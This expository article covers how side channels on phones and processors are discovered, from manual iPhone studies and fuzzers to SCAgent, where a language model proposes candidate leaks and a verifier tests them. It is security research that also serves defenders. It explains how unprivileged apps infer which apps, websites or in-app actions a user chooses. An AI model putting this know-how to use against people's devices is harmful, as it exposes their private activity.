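# Finding side channels with language models: proposer and verifier loops, and the dual-use problem

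## Side channels, and how they were found before language models

When someone unlocks a front door with a phone app, the phone's processor gets busier, its memory use shifts, and it sends a few packets over the network. Another app on the same phone shouldn't be able to learn about the door, but it can usually read the phone's overall memory and network totals, which reflect this activity. *The Danger of Minimum Exposures* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2023) describes this example and reports a test in which a monitoring app had to tell ten smart-home commands apart, including opening the door and opening the garage. The app identified the right command 91% of the time.

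A side channel is an unintended signal from a working system that reveals private data or activity. The attacker works out the secret from something that looks harmless, without breaking in or exploiting a bug to read it. Over several decades, researchers have found side channels in cryptographic software, processors, browsers and phones, mostly through patient work by specialists. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues gave part of that work to a language model, which suggests possible side channels for a second component to check.

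### The basic terms

The target event is the private activity that an attacker wants to infer, such as opening a particular app or visiting a particular website. A trace is a recording of one or more signals over time while a target event happens. In the phone attacks described here, the attacker collects many labelled traces on their own phone, trains a classifier on them, and then uses it to label a trace from the victim's phone.

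Every result in this field also depends on a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker can do and see. Studies of phones mostly assume an unprivileged app, meaning an ordinary installed app that has no special permissions and that the operating system's sandbox keeps away from other apps' data. Studies of processors often assume a more capable attacker. *ABSynthe* (Gras, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) assumes the attacker already runs code on the victim's machine, mainly on the same processor core as the victim's program. An attack that works under that assumption may be useless to a phone app.

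Accuracy is usually compared with the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing. With 100 equally likely apps, chance is 1%, so a classifier that is right 40% of the time does far better than guessing. On a yes-or-no question, 40% would be worse than a coin toss. When some answers are more common than others, the baseline can be higher. In one test by Wang and colleagues, half the traces came from apps absent from the classifier's training data, and the correct answer for those was "unknown". A program that always answered "unknown" would have scored 50%. Their system scored 86%, which is good, but the margin should be measured from 50% rather than 1%.

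### Three kinds of signal, two ways of getting one

Researchers commonly sort side channels by where the signal comes from. Operating-system side channels are signals that an app gets by querying the operating system, such as total free memory, bytes received over the network, and the time a request takes. Microarchitectural side channels come from the processor's internal workings, such as its caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) and its branch prediction (guesses about which way a program will go next). Programs can't read the state of these parts directly, but small differences in speed reveal it. Physical side channels include power consumption and electromagnetic emission.

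The line between physical and operating-system side channels is blurry. Android phones used to let any app read battery data, and *ProcHarvester* (Spreitzer, Kirchengast and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier attack that inferred a phone's location from these readings, since power use varies with the strength of the mobile signal. This channel could be classed as physical, because power is a physical quantity, or as an operating-system channel, because the readings came from the operating system. Xu and colleagues decide such cases by how the attacker takes the measurement. If an ordinary app can get the value or the delay through an interface open to it, they count the channel as an operating-system one, whatever happens in the hardware.

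An attacker can get a signal passively, by reading values that the system already publishes, or actively, by doing something and watching how the system responds. *Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks* (2016), a survey of attacks on mobile devices, classifies reading Linux's public accounting statistics as passive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) describe an active example on the iPhone in *OS-level Side Channels without Procfs*. An app could ask whether a certain file existed in a place it had no right to look. The answer was always no, but it took noticeably longer when the file existed, probably because the system then ran an extra permission check.

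Researchers differ on what counts as passive. Gras and colleagues call their technique passive monitoring, although their spy program runs instructions the whole time and measures how much the victim slows them down. They mean that the spy doesn't force the victim's data out of a cache, as older attacks did.

### Why they are hard to find

Researchers must do four things to establish a new side channel. First, they must choose a private event to target. No complete list of such events exists, and the sensitive ones differ from app to app. Second, they must think of a signal that the event might disturb. This signal is called a candidate channel until it has been checked. Third, they must confirm that the assumed attacker can measure the signal. An unprivileged app can't use a reading that needs administrator rights or that stops when the app goes into the background. Fourth, they must show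 that the signal differs between target events and stays roughly the same when one event repeats. This property is called distinguishability, and researchers measure it as classification accuracy against the chance level.

The second step is the difficult one for processors. Tol, Derya and Sunar (2025) point out in *μRL* that manufacturers rarely disclose design details, so outsiders have to infer a chip's structure from its behaviour. Gras and colleagues describe the traditional approach as choosing one shared component, reverse engineering it on one processor design, and using that knowledge to build an attack. A researcher who wants to study another component, or the next generation of chips, has to start again.

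Trying everything is rarely practical. One established method watches which parts of a program's files become active in the processor's cache when a user presses a key. In *Layered Binary Templating*, Schwarzl, Kraft and Gruss (2022) calculated that the published tool for this would take about 113 days on their test machine to check the Chrome browser's files, which total roughly 210 megabytes. They made the search 1,848 times faster by checking coarse blocks first and then examining closely only the blocks that reacted. Most work on automation similarly depends on finding better ways to choose where to look.

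### From expert search to keywords

The 2018 iPhone study shows what a skilled team could do by hand. At the time, most attacks of this kind targeted Android, where procfs, a set of public statistics files, gave figures for each running app. The iPhone has no procfs, and its operating system gives apps only totals for the whole phone. Zhang and colleagues knew of no published operating-system side channel on it. They inspected the available interfaces and chose six system-wide counters, four for memory and two for network traffic.

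A total for the whole phone is noisy because every app contributes to it. The team used the differences between consecutive readings rather than the readings themselves. They averaged these differences over short windows and replaced each average with a letter according to how high it was, which turned a five-second trace into a string of letters. They then counted how often each short "word" occurred in the string and gave the counts to a standard classifier. Word counts can be compared even when two traces don't line up exactly in time.

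They launched 120 apps ten times each, using eight launches per app for training and two for testing. Random guessing would be right a little under 1% of the time. Most of the counters identified the right app less than 25% of the time on their own, and the best did so slightly more than 40% of the time. All six together reached 89.2%. The figure was 68.5% for 100 websites and 50% for searches for 100 landmarks in the phone's map app. With only two test launches per app, the decimal places aren't reliable, but the jump from single counters to the combination is far too large for that to matter. After this result, later researchers could no longer dismiss a signal for being weak on its own, because an attacker might combine it with others.

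That makes the search much bigger. If weak signals count, somebody has to collect all of them and then work out which go well together. Wang and colleagues took this on five years later, after Apple had restricted some of the counters from the first study. (XiaoFeng Wang is an author of both iPhone papers and of the 2026 one, so the three form a single line of research.)

Their program searched Apple's developer documentation. It started with two short lists, one of words for resources, such as memory and storage, and one of words typical of counters, such as "count" and "time". It expanded the first list with synonyms and acronyms, and the second with words that often appeared near those already on it. It then flagged any documented value that matched as a potential side channel. It found 1,053 across 83 interfaces.

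Using all 1,053 at once would have been slow, and the useless ones would have drowned out the useful ones. So the team looked for a small subset that worked well as a group, which they scored with an existing formula:

Merit = k · r_cf / √(k + k(k − 1) · r_ff)

Here k is the number of signals in the subset, r_cf is the average correlation between the signals and the target event, and r_ff is the average correlation of the signals with one another. The score is higher when the signals correlate strongly with the event and weakly with one another. To take made-up numbers, one signal with a correlation of 0.5 scores 0.5. Four such signals that are copies of each other (r_ff = 1) also score 0.5, so the extra three add nothing. Four that are uncorrelated with one another (r_ff = 0) score 1.

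There are too many subsets of 1,053 signals to try them all, so the program built subsets one signal at a time. It usually added the signal that raised the score most, occasionally added one at random, and restarted the search several times. It chose seven signals for recognising apps and nine for websites. Accuracy was 94.1% over 100 apps and 93.7% over 100 websites.

Better signals clearly account for some of the improvement. When the team replaced their seven signals with the six counters from 2018, accuracy for apps fell to 78.2%. When they kept their seven signals but used the 2018 style of classifier, it fell to 55.8%. They also recorded 50 launches per app, compared with ten in the first study. The headline comparison, 89.2% against 94.1%, therefore doesn't measure what keyword search contributed, and it doesn't show how much Apple's restrictions had weakened the older attack in the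 meantime.

People still picked the target events, wrote the starting keywords, and decided that a side channel would look like a number in a documented interface.

### Programs that generate and test

Other groups automated the loop itself, so that a program generates candidates and a measurement accepts or rejects them without anyone looking at each one. These systems differ in what they search and in how much the result of one test influences the next, and they are discussed below in order of that influence.

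ProcHarvester, the Android tool of Spreitzer and colleagues, needs hardly any human guidance because its candidates are the numbers already listed in the phone's public statistics files. It finds every number that changes often enough to be interesting and logs it while a computer launches apps or opens websites on the phone. To test a number, it compares the recordings using dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes two curves to measure how closely they can match. If recordings of the same app resemble each other more than they resemble recordings of other apps, the number leaks information about which app is running. On Android 7, the best single number identified which of 100 apps was launched in 82.2% of cases, and a majority vote over a group of numbers reached 96%.

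Nobody had to understand why any of these numbers leaked information, which Spreitzer and colleagues rightly count as an advantage. But this also means that a counter can pass the test because of a real correlation that exists only in the experiment. One such counter stopped working when a person launched the apps by tapping the screen, because it reflected activity on the USB connection that the computer had been using to launch them. Most of the other signals still worked when a person tapped, and with them the tool identified 98% of launches among 20 apps.

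The tool can search only the statistics files, and Spreitzer and colleagues deliberately limited it to events used in earlier attacks. Within those limits, the search is thorough. After Android 8 removed one of the files that had leaked most, the tool found much of the same information in another file.

Processors come with no such list, so *Osiris* (2021), by Weber and colleagues, builds candidates by fuzzing, which means generating many inputs automatically and observing the results. Each candidate is a set of three instructions. The first puts part of the processor into a known state, the second may disturb that state, and the third takes a measurement. If the timing depends on whether the second instruction ran, the three form a side channel. Osiris rediscovered known channels and found four new ones. One of the new channels led to an attack on the randomised memory layout that protects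 the core of the operating system, and the hardware fixes in recent processors did not stop it. The published version covers only timing, uses a single instruction in each role, and searches unguided, so near misses do not affect what it tries next.

ABSynthe uses partly successful attempts to guide its search. Gras and colleagues began by running every instruction alongside every other on the two threads of one core and recording how much each slowed the other down. The resulting map was messier than the textbook account of shared components suggests, and it differed between processor designs. A genetic algorithm uses this map to assemble sequences of instructions. It tries a batch, keeps those that reveal most about the program under attack, recombines them and tries again. On one test machine, the resulting sequences were enough to recover a complete 256-bit cryptographic key from a single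 trace every time. The search is efficient but narrow. It looks only for contention, the slowdown when two programs compete for the same part of the processor, and it needs a target program whose secret affects which instructions it runs.

*Microarchitectural Leakage Templates and Their Application to Cache-Based Side Channels* (Ibrahim, Nemati and colleagues, 2022) compared these two systems with a third and found the same restrictions in all three. Each suits only one use case and shrinks the search space to make it manageable, for instance by largely ignoring the values that the instructions operate on.

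The same idea of climbing towards a higher score works on ordinary software. Nilizadeh, Noller and Păsăreanu (2018), in *DIFFUZZ*, hunt for leaks inside the program that holds the secret. Think of a password check that gives up at once when the guess has the wrong length. The quick refusal reveals the length of the real password. To find such things, DifFuzz runs two copies of a program with the same public input but different secrets, and looks for the inputs that make this difference as large as possible:

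δ = |c(P(pub, sec₁)) − c(P(pub, sec₂))|

A fuzzer can search for side channels by running a program twice with the same public input but different secrets, then comparing the time, memory or response size of the two runs. It repeatedly mutates the inputs and keeps any mutation that widens the difference or reaches code it hadn't run before. A strict definition of security would require no difference at all, but nearly every realistic program has some variation, and a tiny one may be impossible to observe from outside.

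DifFuzz found previously unknown leaks in widely used Java software, including Apache's file-transfer server, and the developers confirmed them. It also found leaks in some programs that two other tools had reported as safe. However, a person has to write a small driver for each program, which specifies how to read the inputs and which resource to measure. Finding no leak also doesn't prove that a program is safe, because the fuzzer may have stopped too early.

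A reinforcement learning system learns a general policy for choosing its next move, instead of just keeping its best attempts. AutoCAT applies this to processor caches. *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (Nakanishi and Akiyama, 2025) describes an agent that can access memory and time the access, clear an entry from the cache, let the victim's program run, or guess which address the victim used. A correct guess earns a large reward and every move carries a small penalty, so the agent learns to favour short attacks. It needs no examples of known attacks, but training is slow. One run took more than two hours on a machine with 80 processor cores and produced a single attack. In one configuration, 43% of the agent's moves changed nothing in the cache. Nakanishi and Akiyama penalised such moves, which cut training time by about 5% on average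 and 28% in the best case. In the worst case, training took 57% longer, probably because some of the moves that looked pointless were part of the attack.

Nakanishi and Akiyama ran those experiments on simulated caches, while Tol and colleagues ran their agent on real Intel processors. The agent assembles instruction sequences, the processor runs them, and measurements from the chip supply the agent's next observation and its reward. The agent searches for transient-execution vulnerabilities, a family of flaws that includes Spectre and Meltdown. To save time, a processor does some work before it knows whether that work is needed, and discards the result if it isn't. The discarded work can leave traces in the cache that an attacker can read through a side channel. On two generations of Intel chips, the agent found leaking sequences that the team had not seen reported before. The instruction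 set and the reward limit the agent's search, and Tol and colleagues designed the reward with this family of flaws in mind.

### A space that people drew

All of these programs search a space that a person defined beforehand. ProcHarvester searches the numbers in a set of files; Osiris, ABSynthe and μRL search a processor's instructions; DifFuzz searches the inputs of one program; and AutoCAT searches combinations of four kinds of move. Within that space, a machine can search faster and for longer than any expert, and it finds things that experts had missed, but it will never propose a signal from outside. The keyword search of Wang and colleagues comes closest to an exception, since it starts from documentation that Apple wrote for human readers, but it matches only words, not their meaning. If a page explained that some request takes longer while the graphics chip is busy, but didn't contain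 the right keywords, the program would pass over it, while a specialist would see that it was worth investigating.

Specialists have long worked from written descriptions of how systems behave. Ibrahim and colleagues list descriptions in manuals and code already known to leak as the two general sources of examples an analyst can start from. A language model can read such descriptions at scale and suggest that a certain private event would disturb a certain signal, even if nobody had listed that signal.

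Unlike the older programs, a language model can describe, fluently and in detail, a signal that no system has ever produced. A fuzzer builds its candidates from instructions that exist, and ProcHarvester takes its numbers from files it has just opened, so the only open question is whether they leak information.

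## How a language model proposes leaks and a verifier checks them

SCAgent, which Xu and colleagues published in May 2026, lets a language model suggest signals freely but counts a signal as a side channel only after a verifier has checked it. The team built it for the iPhone and assumed that the attacker has only an unprivileged app.

The general design was in use before it was applied to side channels. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts that such systems share. A search algorithm chooses which past attempts to show a language model, the model writes a new candidate, an evaluator scores it, and an archive stores the result. FunSearch used this design to find new constructions in combinatorics, and AlphaEvolve beat the previous best results on about one in five of the 50-odd unsolved maths problems it attempted. In both systems, the candidate and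 the evaluator are programs, so the loop can run without people. A candidate side channel is harder to score because it is a claim that an app can take a certain reading on a phone and that someone's private activity changes that reading. SCAgent's verifier therefore combines reasoning about documentation with a short measurement.

### From apps to events to leaks

SCAgent works in three stages: it finds sensitive events, finds channels that might reveal them, and measures how much those channels leak.

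In the 2018 and 2023 iPhone studies, people picked the target events. SCAgent gives much of this work to an agent, a language model that operates a phone by tapping, switching tabs and filling in forms. Most such agents run on Android, so the agent explores the Android versions of apps that also exist for the iPhone. For each step, SCAgent records the type of app, the agent's actions and what happened on screen. A language model then judges whether the step would reveal the user's intentions, personal attributes or private circumstances.

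The agent produced 1,433 candidate actions, from which Xu and colleagues selected 18 events, six in each of three apps. The events include searching for flights in a travel app, turning on pregnancy tracking in a health app and choosing a birthday template in TikTok. People matched each event to the same step in the iPhone version of the app, and all measurements were made on iPhones. Because the 18 events were not a random sample, their results can't show what share of the 1,433 actions would leak.

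The discovery loop produces a database of accepted channels. To measure leakage, a language model picks a small set of channels from that database for each target event, avoiding signals that duplicate one another. SCAgent records each event 50 times and keeps ten of the recordings for testing. It turns each recording into a row of numbers and gives the rows to a model pretrained on many artificial tables. That model can label new rows after seeing a few dozen examples, so the team doesn't have to train a new classifier for every pairing of channel and event. The finished attacks were more accurate than those in the two earlier iPhone studies.

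### One round of the loop

The proposer starts with the target event and information about the phone's software, such as documentation and descriptions of its architecture. It also sees the database of channels accepted so far. Xu and colleagues seeded this database with the 11 channels reported in the earlier iPhone studies. These channels give the model examples of plausible leaks and let the team tell rediscoveries from new proposals, but they may also bias the model towards similar channels. SCAgent could in principle start with an empty database, but none of the published runs did.

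The proposer then writes ten candidate channels, each consisting of a signal and a way to measure it. The verifier goes through the ten and keeps those that fit the documentation, that an unprivileged app could measure, and that separate the target events clearly better than guessing. SCAgent adds the survivors to the database:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ ∪ Vₜ

Dₜ is the database at the start of round t, and Vₜ is the set of candidates that passed in that round. The new database is their union (∪), which contains everything in either set, so the database can only grow. If the verifier accepts a channel by mistake, no later step in the loop removes it, and the loop gives it to the proposer as a good example from then on.

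SCAgent discards rejected candidates but gives the proposer a summary of why they failed. If several candidates needed access that the sandbox forbids, for example, the proposer can avoid that class in the next batch. In the published pseudocode, the record of failures resets each round, so the proposer receives the reasons for only the latest rejections, along with every candidate accepted so far.

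How much the feedback helps is unknown. Xu and colleagues tested changes to the channels, the classifier and the language model, but didn't report a run without the feedback. One reason for caution is a comparison, cited by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, in which none of 30 fixed search strategies with the same budget reliably beat a simple baseline across models and problems.

*ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a later system for processors, responds more specifically to different kinds of failure. Its language-model agents take a question about a chip, such as how many entries one of its internal tables holds, then design an experiment, write the test program and interpret the measurements. The system sends a crash back to the agent that wrote the program, and measurements that fit two rival answers back to the agent that designed the experiment. On one commercial chip, it answered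 correctly in 81.3% of attempts, over 16 questions whose answers the team could check independently. Its agents have an easier task than SCAgent's proposer in one respect, because people supply the questions.

People also shaped SCAgent's search, and Xu and colleagues say that it is not an open-ended discovery system. Their instructions to the model set out constraints without listing the channels to be found, but they do point the proposer towards particular parts of the phone, including graphics, memory and storage. Several of the accepted signals come from those parts. People set looser limits than in the keyword search of 2023 and left the model to propose candidates within them.

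### Eighty proposals

The loop stops when the verifier accepts less than 20% of a batch or when the loop reaches a preset budget. With ten candidates per batch, the search continues only if the verifier accepts at least two.

In the main run, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was both proposer and verifier. It made 80 proposals in eight batches, and 39 passed before the 20% rule ended the run. (The published list of 39 contains one entry twice, so there may be only 38 distinct channels.) Under the 20% rule, the last batch must have yielded at most one channel and each earlier batch at least two. The first seven batches therefore yielded at least 38 in total, an average of more than five each.

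These totals could come from a steady decline, with batches of 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 acceptances, or from five or six acceptances in every batch until a sudden drop to almost none. A steady decline would suggest that the proposer was running out of new candidates, while a sudden drop could be partly bad luck.

Bad luck is a real possibility with batches this small. Suppose that each proposal still had a 30% chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance of getting no more than one success in ten would be:

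0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.15

About one batch in seven would end the search even though almost a third of new proposals were still good. If each proposal had a 50% chance of passing, only about 1% of batches would do so. Real proposals within a batch are probably not independent, since one mistaken idea can spoil several of them, which would make unlucky batches more common.

### Why an empty batch doesn't mean a safe phone

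Leaks may remain when the loop stops, because stopping shows only that one proposer, working from particular documents and instructions, has stopped finding new ones. The best evidence for this is the team's comparison of language models. The loop stopped after 50 proposals and 19 acceptances with Grok 3, and after 60 proposals and 34 acceptances with GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro reached 39 acceptances, so the phone almost certainly had more channels to find when the loop with Grok 3 stopped.

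GPT-4o had a larger share of its proposals accepted than Gemini, 57% against 49%, but Gemini's run lasted longer, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that its proposals were better overall. Each model served as both proposer and verifier, so some of the difference may come from how strictly each one judged proposals.

A proposer can stop finding leaks for reasons unrelated to the phone. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that an agent with a long history becomes anchored to its earlier reasoning and changes direction less easily. SCAgent's stopping rule also treats every rejection alike, so ten real signals that are each too weak to pass would end the search, just as ten invented ones would. Yet the 2018 iPhone study had shown that weak signals can be powerful together.

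Software testers have faced the same problem for decades. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species are still undiscovered. The more species the ecologist has caught only once, the more there probably are left to find. Testers can use this method to estimate the risk of stopping, but only for things the fuzzer can find. The method requires a count of repeat catches, and SCAgent steers its proposer away from repeats, so the 80 proposals can't support a similar estimate.

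Baez, Olivas and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, tried to predict what a fuzzer would find if it ran longer. They tested a password check with DifFuzz, which looks for the largest difference in running cost between two secrets. After 3,226 tries, the largest difference was 69 program instructions. A statistical model fitted to those tries predicted a maximum of about 73 over the next 20,000, with a range from 48 to 99. The actual maximum was 96, well above the central prediction. Someone who had stopped early and reported 69 would have understated the leak by more than a quarter. SCAgent does not include such a forecast, so its final count of channels is best read as a minimum, provided the accepted channels are real.

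### How the loop differs from its neighbours

Anyone could paste documentation into a chatbot and ask for a list of side channels. The list might resemble SCAgent's unverified first batch, with good and bad ideas mixed together and nothing to distinguish them.

In *uGen*, Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) studied a different task, writing proofs of concept, which are programs that show a known weakness can be exploited on a given machine. To find out how much a language model needs besides a request, they tried four set-ups ten times each, with one model and one processor. The agents could run code in every set-up. A single agent with specialised hardware measurements but no reference material never succeeded, and with reference material added it succeeded five times. A pair of agents, one writing and one checking, succeeded once with reference material alone and seven times when it also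 had the measurements, so the checking agent was of little use without them. Ten runs are too few to separate five successes from seven, but the gap between one and seven is harder to put down to chance.

Fuzzers have always used measurements. Unlike *Osiris*, which draws its candidates from a machine-readable specification, SCAgent can waste tries on signals that don't exist, but it needs far fewer tries. The password experiment by Baez and colleagues went through 23,226 samples in an hour, while SCAgent's main run had 80 proposals.

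Better-informed guesses had already saved work in fuzzing. *SoK* (Murali, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) compares tools that search processors for undocumented instructions. One tool tested about 937 million mostly random candidates. Another used rules about how instructions are built and found the same number of undocumented instructions after testing 242 million. *SoK* still lists intelligent input generation among the field's unmet needs. A language model might meet this need. It can also use feedback that gives a reason in words, as SCAgent's proposer does, whereas a conventional fuzzer uses a number, such as the size of a time difference.

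Language models that review code for flaws can explain their findings, but if they only read the program, they have no evidence from running it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) identifies this as a source of both false alarms and missed flaws. In tests on Android drivers, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) found that letting a language model make the final decision often removed more false alarms, but every model tested also rejected confirmed bugs. Side channels are especially hard to find by reading code, because there may be no faulty line. Two apps can work as intended and still leak information through the storage or graphics chip they share.

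Some code-searching agents do run the program, which makes them more similar to SCAgent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, analysed 300 runs of one such agent and estimated that checking a suspected flaw took 11 times as long as proposing it. On average, the agent proposed 32 flaws per run, began to check 24, and abandoned 63% of those checks, so many of its ideas were never confirmed or ruled out. SCAgent sends every candidate in a batch to the verifier, which is feasible because the batches are small and the measurement is only a quick first test.

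### A fallible hypothesis generator

Xu and colleagues call the language model a fallible hypothesis generator. They expect it to produce ideas worth testing, but don't treat its confidence as evidence that the ideas are right.

Language models sometimes recommend software packages (ready-made code that programmers download by name) that don't exist. This is a hallucination, a confident statement about something that does not exist or does not work as described. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports that 16 of 17 models treated an invented package as real when asked for help with it. One of them supplied installation instructions, a usage example, a list of settings and a security tip. So the amount of detail in an answer doesn't show whether its subject exists.

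Newer models still have this problem. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names, so agreement between models doesn't show that a package exists. These rates don't carry over to side channels, where a model makes claims about how a system behaves as well as naming things.

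A wrong proposal does limited harm if the verifier catches it. SCAgent rejected 41 of 80 proposals and still ended with a long list of channels to study. A wrong acceptance does more harm because it enters the database and influences what the proposer suggests next. Churilov could check whether a package existed by looking up its name in a public registry. No registry lists the signals that leak from a phone, so SCAgent's verifier has to use documentation and a short measurement to judge whether a proposed channel is real.

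## What keeps the proposals realistic

SCAgent's verifier runs up to three checks on each candidate channel, in a fixed order, and stops at the first failure. The language model first compares the candidate with the system's documentation, then judges whether an unprivileged app could take the measurement. The third check is a short test on a phone, which shows whether the signal distinguishes the target events.

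This order saves effort, because reasoning takes less work than recording traces. If the model approves a signal that doesn't exist, the phone test will probably expose the error, since there will be nothing to record. But a real signal that the model rejects never gets tested, so that error goes unnoticed.

### Agreement with the documentation

A candidate passes the first check if it matches documented or observable behaviour. Suppose the proposer suggests reading a particular app's memory use. The iPhone gives apps only totals for the whole phone, so the documentation contradicts the proposal and the verifier should reject it.

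A model can make mistakes even when it is given the correct documentation. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, gave 11 models descriptions of 270 recent changes to well-known Python libraries and asked for code that used the new versions. Among the answers that tried to adopt the change, only 42.55% ran. Adding the full documentation raised this to 66.36%. Some failures came from models using the old version they had learned in training. Most of the models were small or fairly old, so newer ones probably do better. But a verifier that also relies on outdated training data could approve a reading that no longer works as it once did. This could easily happen on the iPhone, because Apple has responded to earlier attacks by updating some figures less often and making them less precise.

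The reference material can also be wrong. Churilov originally checked package names against lists from 2025, then replaced the lists with live lookups in the registries. The new version also stopped counting correct code as a hallucination when it used a package's second name. The measured hallucination rate fell by about a fifth for every model, as some of the packages previously counted as invented were real.

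A documentation check on side channels is more prone to this error, because manuals explain what a feature is for but seldom what information it leaks. For example, they may not mention that two apps sharing a chip can slow each other down. Xu and colleagues may have meant the allowance for observable behaviour to cover such cases, but they don't explain how the model can determine, before any measurements, that a behaviour is observable.

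Developers of other tools don't leave this decision to the model. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) uses fixed rules to compare AI-written code with specifications drawn from documentation, on the grounds that models acting as judges are either too optimistic or too ready to find fault. Fixed rules could settle whether an interface exists but not whether opening a certain app changes what the interface returns, and a candidate channel depends on both.

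### What an ordinary app can do

The second check compares the candidate with the threat model. Xu and colleagues assume an unprivileged app that looks harmless and has an ordinary reason to keep running in the background, such as playing audio. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, such an app can get information from outside itself only through services that the system provides, and it can work in the background only through interfaces meant for that purpose. Apple's *Energy Efficiency Guide for iOS Apps* adds that the system may suspend a background app unless the app is finishing a task for the user or running in a declared background mode.

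A proposal that relies on the camera would fail here, because the system disconnects the camera when the app leaves the screen. But a verifier that rejected every candidate the sandbox appears to block would have missed the file-existence channel from the 2018 iPhone study, where the delay revealed whether a file existed. Xu and colleagues try to prevent this by telling the model to consider whether the delay itself carries information.

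The model's check can also wrongly approve a candidate, and the phone test may not correct the mistake. The team took its main measurements on jailbroken phones, which have some of Apple's restrictions removed, because this made automatic recording possible. Xu and colleagues state that the attack itself needs no jailbreak, and they repeated two of their tests on a recent version of the operating system. Still, a successful reading on a jailbroken phone is weaker evidence of what the sandbox normally allows than one on an ordinary phone.

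According to Apple's *Describing use of required reason API*, the App Store has rejected apps since May 2024 if they use certain interfaces without declaring an approved reason. Apple also forbids using these interfaces to identify a device or a person, even if the user has agreed to tracking. But a dishonest developer can declare a plausible reason and then use the data for something else. The rules make an attack riskier but not technically impossible, so a verifier that treated them as a barrier would wrongly reject channels that a real attacker could use.

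### Whether the signal separates the events

For the third check, SCAgent records short traces of the target events and measures how accurately the candidate signal alone identifies them. These traces come only from the training data, so a channel can't enter the database through a lucky result on the traces later used to evaluate the finished attack.

This check should remove signals like a phone's temperature. Temperature is a real signal, but it takes minutes to change and rises during almost any heavy use, so it reveals little about which app someone has just opened.

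A pass shows that the signal and the events were correlated in the experiment, but not why. *There's Always a Bigger Fish* (Cook, Drean and colleagues, 2022) re-examined an attack that recognised websites from how quickly a program could read through a block of memory as large as the processor's cache. Researchers had generally agreed that the cache was the source of the leak. Cook and colleagues removed the memory reads, leaving a program that did little more than count, and it still told 100 websites apart with up to 96.6% accuracy. It beat the published attack in all but one of the set-ups they tried. The main source of the leak was interrupts, brief pauses while the processor deals with something else, such as arriving network data.

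The original attack would have easily passed SCAgent's third check, even though its explanation was wrong. A wrong explanation can lead defenders to fix the wrong thing. Cook and colleagues cut the accuracy of their own attack from 96.6% to 5.2% by adding randomness to the timer, whereas a defender who believed the accepted explanation would have worked on the cache. Wrong explanations also affect the count of channels, since two signals with different explanations may reflect the same activity.

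The test conditions can also create a correlation, as they did when *ProcHarvester* detected the cable that was controlling the phone. SCAgent's accepted channels include a motion sensor reading. This reading could depend on what someone is viewing, since sound from the speaker could shake the phone slightly. But it might also have drifted during a long recording session. If the team recorded every visit to one website in a row, drift alone would make that website's traces resemble one another. Xu and colleagues don't report the order of the recordings or the accuracy of this channel on its own, so it is unclear whether the reading reveals the website or only reflects drift.

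### What the verifier rejected

Xu and colleagues compared three language models and also sorted the rejected proposals by type. The last two rows below compare each column's sum with the number of proposals the paper reports.

| Outcome | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke background limits | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Broke the sandbox | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Carried too little information | 30 | 10 | 15 |
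| Duplicated another channel | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| Accepted | 39 | 34 | 19 |
| Sum of the rows above | 80 | 70 | 49 |
| Proposals reported | 80 | 60 | 50 |

The numbers in Gemini's column add up. Of its 41 rejected proposals, 30 failed the third check, so by the paper's definition of that category, measurement did most of the filtering. But the verifier's instructions also allow the model to reject a candidate for low expected accuracy, so some of the 30 may never have been tested on a phone.

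The other two columns don't add up. GPT-4o's entries total 70 for 60 proposals, and Grok 3's total 49 for 50. According to the text, Grok 3 also produced the most duplicates, but the table lists 3 for Grok 3 and 12 for GPT-4o. If the correct counts were 4 for Grok 3 and 2 for GPT-4o, both columns would match their totals and Grok 3 would have the most duplicates. This is only a guess, and the team would have to issue a correction to settle it.

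The duplicates matter least for judging hallucination. Xu and colleagues attribute the background and sandbox failures to hallucination, because the models described access that apps don't have, even though the instructions had asked for signals that work in the background. These failures made up 10 of Gemini's 80 proposals (about 13%), 14 of GPT-4o's 60 (23%) and 12 of Grok 3's 50 (24%).

The true rates may be higher, because the table has no row for proposals that contradict the documentation. The paper gives contradiction as the fourth reason for rejection in one place and duplication in another. Either the first check rejected nothing, or its rejections were counted under other categories. So we can't tell from the published counts how often a model invented a signal outright, which was the original worry about hallucination.

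Gemini made more proposals that carried too little information than the other two models did. Xu and colleagues expected this because Gemini made more proposals overall and explored more broadly. The number of proposals can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini also had the highest share of such proposals, at 38% compared with 30% for Grok 3 and 17% for GPT-4o. Among the candidates that seem to have reached the phone, 34 of GPT-4o's 44 (77%) were informative enough to pass, compared with about 56% for both Gemini and Grok 3. Gemini did, however, describe fewer impossible signals.

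One run per model is weak evidence for any ranking, particularly as each model judged its own proposals. The comparison would also be hard to repeat exactly, because Xu and colleagues name the three models but don't give their versions. Companies update models without changing their names, and the versions can behave differently. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that more than a fifth didn't identify their models precisely enough.

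### Twice the chance level

A candidate passes the third check if its accuracy is at least twice the chance level:

Acc ≥ 2 × chance level

A signal must identify the correct app or website 2% of the time when there are 100 equally likely options, and the correct activity inside one app 33% of the time when there are six. The published instructions to the proposer are about websites, so the 2% threshold probably applied in the runs above.

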